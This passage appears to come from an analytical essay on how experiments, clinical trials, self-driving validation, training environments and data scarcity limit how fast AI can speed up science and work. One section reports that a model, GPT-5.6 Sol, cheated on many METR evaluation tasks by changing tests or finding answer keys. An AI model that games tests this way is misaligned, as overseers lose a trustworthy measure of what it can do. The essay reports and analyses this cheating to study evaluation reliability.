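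### More tests or faster rounds?

Two laboratories can run about the same number of tests a day and still learn at very different speeds:

| Laboratory | Tests a day | Average time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | about 200 | a month |
| PoLARIS | 240, at the pace of its 12-hour run | 6 minutes |

Ginkgo's robots tested about 6,000 mixtures in a month, in one large batch. At its usual pace, PoLARIS could run 7,200 tests in a month and use each result to choose the next test. Large batches work well for searching many independent recipes, but short rounds matter more when each step depends on the last, as in Ord's feedback loops.

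Software can also reduce the number of experiments needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of automated laboratories and found a median acceleration factor of six, meaning that a simpler reference strategy typically needed six times as many experiments to get equally good results. The factor tended to be larger when there were more settings to adjust. It doesn't measure how long each experiment took, and a skilled chemist might do better than the reference strategy.

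### Methods can improve during a project

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA, started in 1990 and was supposed to take 15 years. By early 1999, it had read about a tenth of the genome. At that average speed, the rest would have taken more than 70 years. A little over a year later, a rough draft covered about nine tenths. In April 2003, the project announced that it had finished.

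The early average was a poor basis for a forecast because the scientists had deliberately spent the first years on maps and better methods. In the late 1990s, they also got machines that sorted DNA fragments in hair-thin tubes instead of in slabs of gel that technicians had to prepare and load by hand. The new machines finished each run faster and needed less work, so laboratories could run hundreds of them side by side.

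The genome was well suited to this, since laboratories can read most pieces of DNA in any order. But about 8% of it was still missing in 2003, mostly very repetitive stretches. Scientists couldn't assemble these from short fragments, however many they read. They filled the gaps in 2022, using instruments that read much longer pieces.

An AI that worked on better instruments from the start might shorten such a project considerably, but it would help less with a project that has to wait for changes in the human body.

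### How long does a clinical trial have to be?

Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks. They give it to half the patients, give the others a placebo, and wait until 300 patients have had a heart attack. If patients who haven't had one yet suffer them at a rate of 10% a year, the waiting time $t$ follows from this equation, where $N$ is the number of patients:

$$N\left(1 - e^{-0.1t}\right) = 300$$

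With 1,000 patients, the trial takes about 3.6 years. With 3,000, it takes about one year.

The number of heart attacks needed depends on how well the drug works, because a small benefit is easy to confuse with luck. For a trial that should have an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a standard approximation is:

$$d \approx \frac{31}{(\ln h)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of heart attacks and $h$ is the rate on the drug divided by the rate on the placebo. If everyone joins on the same day and the overall rate stays at 10%, the trial takes this long:

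| Share of heart attacks the drug prevents | Heart attacks needed | 1,000 patients | 3,000 patients | 30,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2,800 | impossible | 27 years | 1 year |
| Just over a quarter | 300 | 3.6 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| Half | 65 | 8 months | 11 weeks | 8 days |

The shortest times are unrealistic. A drug that takes three months to work won't show any benefit after eight days, even with 30,000 patients. Recruiting that many people could also take longer than the trial itself.

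Still, excellent treatments get through trials faster. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their COVID vaccine on more than 43,000 people, starting in July 2020. By November, 170 of them had fallen ill with COVID, eight in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group.

Larger trials are also more likely to find rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of missing the harm completely. With 30,000 people, the chance is 5%.

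Larger trials don't reveal late harms any sooner. If a drug causes cancer after five years, a one-year trial won't show it, even with a million patients. From the 1940s, American doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom were by then in their teens or early twenties. An AI that understood the body much better might predict such a harm, but researchers would have to check its predictions against other late harms before relying on them.

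### Measuring something that changes sooner

Researchers can shorten a trial with a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that changes before the disease does. In HIV, for example, a good drug reduces the amount of virus in the blood within weeks, while AIDS takes years to develop.

Relying on a bad surrogate can kill patients. Doctors used to give some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which compared two of the drugs with a placebo over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

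Like a simulator, a surrogate saves a lot of time once researchers have checked it against the real outcome, but the first check has to wait for that outcome to occur. A surrogate that works for one kind of drug may fail for a drug that acts on the body differently.

### How much of the delay is regulation?

Testing a drug in people commonly takes six years or more, in three phases with progressively more patients. The US Food and Drug Administration then aims to decide whether to approve it within about ten months, or six for urgent drugs, so instant decisions would save less than a year. However, regulators also influence how large and long the trials are, and researchers often wait for permission, funding or patients between phases.

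In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what AI could achieve if all goes well, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei blames bureaucracy for part of the delay in clinical trials, but he thinks much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months, and he says approval arguably should have taken only about two.

Testing the Pfizer vaccine in two months would have required a different kind of trial. The two doses were given three weeks apart, and the American regulator wanted at least half the participants to be observed for two months after the second. Together these take almost three months, not counting the earlier safety tests. Regulators could have accepted more risk, which might have saved many lives during the pandemic, but they would have known less about the vaccine.

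The first treatment based on CRISPR, a gene-editing method, also had a very large effect. It treats sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients whom researchers had followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe attack. The trial could be small because the treatment worked so well, but researchers still had to follow patients for at least a year to see whether they stayed free of severe attacks.

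### Do AI-designed drugs do better in trials?

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered drugs had passed each phase of clinical trials up to 2023. Between 80% and 90% passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, compared with roughly half of drugs in general. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That is close to the usual rate, though only ten drugs had got that far.

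This suggests that AI has helped to design molecules that the body tolerates, but there is little sign that it can predict which molecules will cure a disease. If more candidates succeed, companies need fewer attempts for each useful drug, but each trial still takes as long.

One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a larger trial has to confirm the benefit.

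Insilico reported that finding a molecule worth developing took about 18 months from the start of the project. More than three years then passed between the start of the first full safety trial in early 2022 and the publication of the 12-week trial in June 2025.

### A century of biology in ten years?

Amodei's essay is also an attempt to estimate how far intelligence can speed up science as a whole. He imagines millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He lists five things that would limit them:

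- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals take time, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Like Kelly, he gives the example of particle physics.
- **Complexity.** Chaotic systems would stay hard to predict.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would respect many of these limits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

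Amodei thinks AI will gradually get round most of these limits, for example by developing cell tests that replace animal tests. He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. He is very sceptical that it could bring 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

He bases his estimate on the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. These are mostly new tools, such as gene editing and better microscopes. He thinks many of them don't depend on each other, so many brilliant researchers could work on them at the same time. As evidence that researchers are the bottleneck, he says CRISPR had been known in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize it could edit genes.

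The history of CRISPR supports him only partly. In 1987, Japanese researchers reported strange repeats in bacterial DNA but didn't know what they were for. In 2005, others noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched viruses, which they could do only because laboratories had by then sequenced many viruses. Experiments in 2007 showed that CRISPR protects bacteria from infection, and in 2012 researchers showed that they could direct it to cut chosen DNA. Better thinkers would surely have needed less than 25 years, but some of that time was spent collecting data and running experiments that built on one another.

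The forecast may be too fast for two other reasons. The chemist Derek Lowe has long argued that drugs fail in trials mostly because researchers choose the wrong target in the body or because the drugs are toxic. Designing molecules faster doesn't solve either problem. The institutional delays that Blekhman describes, such as negotiations over data, would also remain unless institutions changed.

Other critics find the forecast too slow. They object that AI in Amodei's forecast seems to stay only a little smarter than the best humans for a decade, although it could presumably build much smarter successors. Those successors might produce far more robots, energy and computing power, and robots as dexterous as people could speed up laboratory work at least tenfold. Amodei expects AI to keep improving, but thinks its effect on science will increasingly depend on the other limits. He doesn't rule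 out 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

The forecast fits some diseases better than others. If a treatment needs four rounds of trials and each takes a year, researchers can finish within five years. Ageing is much harder. Amodei suggests that the human lifespan could double to about 150 years, and he says the most important requirement may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that quickly shows whether a treatment slows ageing. Researchers would have to follow treated patients for decades to be sure that the biomarker predicts how long people live, since a patient treated at 70 would take 80 years to reach 150.

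## Does AI have to learn ordinary work from the real world?

Most jobs, such as planning business trips, chasing unpaid invoices or driving a taxi, don't depend on lab experiments or medical trials. But an AI learning one of these jobs may still have to wait for things to go wrong, because people often find out how a job can fail only by doing it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. A new method, such as the language model, can arrive suddenly. A product that uses it to do somebody's job takes much longer, because developers improve the product by studying its failures in use. Those failures take time to occur, and people tolerate few of them.

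Their main example compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better practice data, which improved performance further. This took hours for AlphaZero and more than two decades for self-driving cars. AlphaZero could lose a million games without hurting anybody, but a car company has to trust each version of its software before letting it drive much further.

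Suppose a company lets each version drive ten times as many miles as the one before. Getting from 10,000 miles to 100 million takes four expansions. If the company needs two years to be confident enough for each one, the four expansions take eight years, however fast its engineers think.

An AI that books flights can do less damage, but wrong tickets still cost money. Narayanan and Kapoor add that workers never write down much of what they know. An AI may therefore have to learn separately in each organization, and privacy rules may stop developers from combining the lessons.

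One of their examples is a program that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well on Epic's own data but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This is an excellent clue in old records, but a prediction that relies on it comes too late to help doctors on the ward.

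This is weaker evidence for a speed limit than it looks, because a careful enough reasoner could have found the mistake by reading the list of inputs, without waiting for patients to fall ill. The speed limit has to come from failures that nobody could have foreseen with the information available.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They expect AI's benefits and risks to come mainly from its use, so a very fast research loop inside an AI company wouldn't contradict them as long as the results spread slowly.

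### Could practice on easy tasks be enough?

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, pressed Narayanan on whether an AI could practise where data is plentiful, such as in games and code, and carry its skills over to jobs where data is scarce. Their discussion, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, appeared in the magazine Asterisk in April 2025. Cotra suggested that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real examples needed to learn a lawyer's job from ten million to 10,000.

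If each example is a task that takes a week, 1,000 law offices could supply 10,000 examples in ten weeks, but ten million would take them about 190 years. So whether the speed limit matters could depend almost entirely on how well skills transfer.

Narayanan agreed that it would count against his view if skills learned in games transferred well to real work, or if simulations became truly convincing. But he thought the harm done by mistakes mattered as well as the supply of data. He said AI tools that write research reports were already more useful than agents that shop online, because errors in a report do less harm than buying the wrong thing.

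They also disagreed about why AI was unreliable. Narayanan described a gap between capability and reliability, where a system can do a task but can't be trusted to do it every time. Cotra suspected that AI lacked one or two skills, such as noticing its own errors and learning from few examples. If she is right, a single advance could make AI reliable at many jobs at once. Narayanan thought slow, gradual progress was more likely, but accepted that it wasn't logically necessary.

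Narayanan said he would find it most convincing if developers produced any real-world skill, from driving to wedding planning, mostly in a laboratory. Cotra suggested two other observations, and he agreed that either would change his views considerably. One was the arrival in 2025 or 2026 of a general assistant that could, out of the box, send emails and book flights well enough for people to want it. The other was AI companies letting AI lead teams and move large sums of money.

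Cotra has since become more impressed by AI's progress in software. In January 2026, she expected AI to succeed at about half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released in February already succeeded at about half of the 12-hour tasks. She raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

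That makes a fast software loop more plausible, but it is weak evidence about whether AI's skills transfer to ordinary work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) finds AI strongest at software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. Checking whether AI has planned a wedding well is expensive and difficult.

Narayanan has shifted his position slightly. In May 2026, he and his co-authors criticized Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916, partly because Google hadn't released the code. But the same article, *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), accepts the growing evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods on certain tasks. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology,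 2026), Narayanan said that AI companies could achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. He still expects the effect on ordinary jobs to take decades.

He based this partly on his team's tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Ordinary tests give the same 70% score to a model that does the same 70% of tasks correctly every time and to one that fails unpredictably at any task three times in ten. A company can give the first model the tasks it always does correctly, but the second is nearly useless without supervision.

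The measurements show that reliability lags behind, but they don't show that developers can improve it only through real use. A company could also train a model to be consistent by having it repeat simulated tasks.

### What happened with self-driving cars?

In March 2004, the American military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. The best one got about seven miles before it became stuck. The next year, five vehicles finished a course of more than 130 miles. Google started its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009, but did not open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix.

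Rare events caused much of the delay in developing self-driving cars. A car can practise lane changes thousands of times a day, but it seldom encounters a mattress falling off a lorry. If a particular hazard occurs once in ten million miles, a fleet has to drive about 200 million miles to record 20 examples.

Proving that a car is safe takes even longer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated this in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive $n$ miles without one, where:

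$$e^{-1.09n/100{,}000{,}000} = 0.05$$

That makes $n$ about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance, while 2,500 cars would need six months. A bigger fleet speeds up the experiment because most of it can be run in parallel. But strictly speaking, the count starts again with every major change to the software, and a company can't responsibly put 2,500 cars on the road to find out whether they kill people.

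One bad accident can also end the experiment. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner later gave up on the robotaxi business.

Waymo has driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of virtual ones, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026). Human drivers would have about two fatal accidents in 200 million miles, so even Waymo has barely driven far enough to compare its death rate with theirs. Injuries are far more common, so it can compare injury rates much sooner.

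In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo says in *The Waymo World Model* (2026) that the model can simulate a tornado or an encounter with an elephant and produce matching data for the car's cameras and laser scanners. A spokeswoman told TTNews that older simulators were limited by what the company's cars had recorded on the road, while the new one can create situations the cars have never encountered.

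The simulation of an elephant may not have to be very accurate, because the car should slow down and keep its distance whatever the elephant does next. Accuracy matters much more at a busy junction, where other drivers react to the car and a small misjudgement can cause a crash. Waymo has plenty of recordings of busy junctions, so it can check the simulator against them where errors would do the most harm.

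Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo also says the world model will help it expand to more cities. That was a promise about a new tool, not a measured result. Waymo's expansion had already sped up without it. After Phoenix, the company took until 2024 to open its service to everyone in San Francisco, then added Los Angeles the same year and Austin and Atlanta in 2025. More openings in 2026 can't show by themselves that the world model helped, because experience from earlier cities would have made later ones easier anyway. Opening in a new city also takes permits, depots and cars.

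Home robots may be following a similar path. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes a startup whose robots practiced a small amount in-house and then performed better in homes they had never seen. The startup says this transfer improved as it trained the underlying model on more data, which supports Cotra's hope for transfer. But it also says that difficult rare cases and failures that appear late still keep its robots from being reliable, as Narayanan would expect.

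### How does an imitation office work?

Developers can also build training environments for office work, each with a task, some tools and an automatic score. The task might be to email every customer whose invoice is more than 30 days overdue. The tools would be copies of an email program, a spreadsheet and a customer database, filled with invented records.

The AI model reads the records and sends emails until it stops. A program then checks that each late customer got one email with the right amount and that nobody else got one. The developer might run the task 64 times from the same starting point, then use reinforcement learning to make whatever worked more likely.

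AI can help build simulated office software. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, the software blogger simonw describes how the company had coding agents build copies of Slack, Google Docs and other office programs from their public documentation. StrongDM used the copies to test its own software and could run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures too dangerous to try on the real services.

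Good training environments still take work to build. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an essay on the limits of automated AI research, describes the methods of Mechanize, a company that sells these environments. One engineer spends about a week on each environment, which corrects a single failure noticed in a leading model. If each of 1,000 occupations needed 200 environments, building them all would take about 4,000 years of engineering work.

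This work is expensive rather than slow, since 8,000 engineers could finish it in six months and AI could take over much of it. The delay is harder to avoid if failures can only be discovered one at a time. For example, an invoice agent might have to get the amounts right before anyone discovers that it sends reminders to customers who have just gone bankrupt.

Developers also have trouble scoring work when the result comes much later. Suppose a chain of shops wants to know which of two pricing strategies earns more over a year. If the better one adds 2% to profits, and profits vary between shops by about 20% for other reasons, the chain would need to try each strategy in about 1,600 shops for a year to get one answer. An environment can give a score the same afternoon, but only if its designers already know how customers will behave.

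Other work has no single right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that sorting legal requests by subject is easy to score, while lawyers can reasonably disagree about the strategy in a court filing. A developer can use another AI model to grade the filing against a checklist, but the developer will then be rewarding filings that look good to that model. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written software changes that automatic graders accept, even though checking should be easiest in software.

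### Learning the score instead of the job

An AI that practises for a score may learn to get the score without doing the work, for example by changing the test or finding the answer key. METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time.

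Sol cheated on so many tasks that its result was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement of what the model could do.

The higher estimate is about 25 times the lower one, or more than four and a half doublings. According to Cotra, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, the difference between the two ways of counting equals more than two years of progress.

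METR could detect the cheating because it had records of what the model did and knew what the tasks were supposed to test. An AI company that lets AI build thousands of training environments will have a harder time detecting it. If neither the builder nor the grader understands a job well, scores can rise for months before somebody tries the model in a real office and finds that it has learned the wrong thing. The company then has to fix the environments, so the wait for that first real test adds to the time it takes to improve the model.

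### Would a shortage of data stop an intelligence explosion?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) acknowledges many of these problems but argues that they probably wouldn't hold AI back for long. Its argument starts with a software-only explosion inside an AI company, in which AI becomes extremely good at AI research and then develops a better way to learn everything else.

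One objection is that AI would need millions of examples of every job, because today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever hears or reads. Forethought replies that the explosion would produce a learning method at least as efficient as a person's, so AI would need no more examples than a new employee does.

Forethought thinks a learning method that AI developed on computer tasks would also work in a real office, because learning methods transfer far better than the networks they produce. A network trained on chess is no good at Go, but the method behind AlphaZero can learn either game. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for life as hunter-gatherers, yet people use it to learn string theory.

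These examples are good evidence of what a method can learn, but weaker evidence of how quickly. AlphaZero's method works for both chess and Go, but it needs millions of games of each. An AI could find a method that learns programming from a few examples because programming tasks have a lot in common, but the same method might need many more examples to learn nursing.

Another worry is that AI has improved by training on ever more data, and the supply can't keep growing. Forethought answers that a software explosion consists of getting the same abilities from less data and computation, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. It thinks an explosion could fail if better algorithms help only in ever larger training runs, but it counts that as a shortage of chips.

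Data quality is a bigger problem. AI companies now pay experts to show their AI systems how to do difficult work. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it can't learn much from them and has to make better examples itself, by thinking longer or practising on tasks whose answers it can check.

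If AI invents a replacement for the transformer, it will also have no human writing about the new method to learn from. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code. Without such material, the AI might briefly be worse at research with the new method than people were with the transformer. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax".

It expects these two problems to slow the explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise need four months to become somewhat superhuman and one more to become superintelligent. If the lack of human data makes each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half, so the second is still much faster.

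The result is different if the shortage adds a fixed wait instead of a percentage:

| | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage of data | 4 months | 1 month | 1 week |
| Each step takes 50% longer | 6 months | 6 weeks | 10 to 11 days |
| Each step needs an extra month of data | 5 months | 2 months | 5 to 6 weeks |

In the last row, waiting for data makes every step take at least a month, which is a floor like the one in Ord's model. Forethought has good reason to expect no such wait for AI research itself, because an AI company can watch its own AI do research all day and see the failures immediately. That reason doesn't apply to work in a hospital or on a building site.

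For those jobs, Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each could record their screens and wear cameras. In four months, this would give AI about 300 years of experience per job. A problem that each worker meets once in 30 years would turn up about ten times, but one that occurs once in 1,000 years of work probably wouldn't turn up. Four months is also too short to see the result of a decision that takes a year to play out. Old records could fill some of these gaps.

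Companies might also refuse to share what makes them special. Forethought expects AI companies to pay them well, or to train a separate AI that works only for them. In a footnote, it gives an example of how such deals could fail. A bread company, a butter company and a cheese company earn $1 each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third company can demand $4 of that because nobody can make a cheese sandwich without its product. Any company offered $3 or less therefore does better by refusing to sell.

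Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, and guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of its end. It is less sure about the time before the explosion, when developers may need a lot of data on how people do AI research. One reader commented that if good research itself requires learning quickly from a few results, AI may need human-like learning before an explosion can start, so the explosion couldn't be what produces that ability.

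### The case for learning on the job

Reed reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the data it needs to practise most jobs. He thinks only wide use of AI in the economy can make up for this, not better learning or simulation. An AI that kept improving in isolation, he adds, would get better at its tests without getting better at the work. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

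He thinks efficient learning doesn't help when there is nothing to learn from, even if an AI needs 1,000 times fewer examples. The internet contains a great deal of advice about negotiation but hardly any complete records of people negotiating. Programming is the exception, since the code on the internet is the work itself rather than a description of it.

As an example, Reed says that Claude writes convincingly about the card game Dominion but plays it badly. This shows that reading about a task is a poor substitute for practising it, but not that the practice has to happen in the real world, because a computer could practise Dominion by playing against itself.

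Reed's better argument is about markets. A company finds out whether people want a new product by offering it to them. Before that, many of them have no opinion about it, so an AI can't find the answer in existing data, however much computing power it has. It could still make a good guess from how people reacted to similar products, but the less the new product resembles earlier ones, the worse the guess will be.

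The essay's argument is weaker for AI working outside the data centre. A new employee also arrives without any record of how the company works, and becomes useful within months. Reed answers that AI couldn't develop such a flexible way of learning without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought thinks computer tasks are varied enough, and suggests testing this by developing a learning method on coding and mathematics, then seeing how well it learns World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and old government computer systems. If the method needed far more examples of the new tasks than of the old ones, Reed's position would look much stronger.

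Reed also concedes that an AI company could hire workers and build factories to collect its own data. The speed of the explosion would still depend on how fast the company could hire and build.

### Experience at the world's pace

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want AI to learn mostly by doing. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI has used up much of what it can learn from human data. Their agents would act over months or years and learn from measured results instead of people's opinions of their answers. A fitness assistant, for instance, could learn from its users' heart rates and sleep.

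AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. This practice didn't have to wait for anything in the outside world.

With a million users, the fitness assistant would collect more than 80,000 years of experience in a month, and could soon tell which advice helps people sleep. But it would still need decades to learn directly which advice helps them live longer. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the time needed to act in the physical world and see the consequences may be a natural brake on AI's self-improvement.

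Narayanan has come to a similar view of how AI must learn but draws a different lesson. In slides for a World Bank conference, he wrote that AI now "needs to learn by doing", and that the speed of adoption therefore limits the speed of innovation.

Adoption needn't be slow if AI can share what it learns. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's idea of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Human workers share little of their experience with each other. If a million copies of an AI each worked for a day and combined their lessons that evening, every copy would start the next morning with about 2,700 years of experience. Patel thinks this could cause an intelligence explosion even without better algorithms.

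Such an AI would learn common tasks very quickly. But it would first have to be good enough for a million employers to want it, which is the same difficulty Goldberg's robots face. And doing a million one-day jobs wouldn't give it the experience of working on one project for a year.

### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Many of the answers AI would need are about people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect experiments on people and organizations to remain slow because societies probably won't let AI developers run them on a huge scale, and they think societies shouldn't. An AI could avoid the problem if it could experiment on simulated people instead.

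Some early results looked very good. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, in which researchers show people different messages and compare their answers. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, out of a maximum of 1.

Researchers have also built "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) made twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins and compared 164 results. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's.

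The two results can both be right because they measure different things. A message might raise donations by 5% on average, while individual donations vary enormously for personal reasons. A simulation can predict the 5% average without predicting who will give. That is enough for a government choosing between two letters to taxpayers. A doctor who wants to know whether a particular patient will take her pills needs a prediction for that patient.

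Even a group's average is harder to predict outside a survey. People who say they would save more money often don't, and a new tax rule changes the behavior of employers, banks and accountants, who then affect one another. In the twin studies, detailed information about each person did little to improve predictions of the group's average. An economist could still use simulated people to narrow 50 draft letters to the three most promising, then send those to real taxpayers and count the payments once the deadline has passed.
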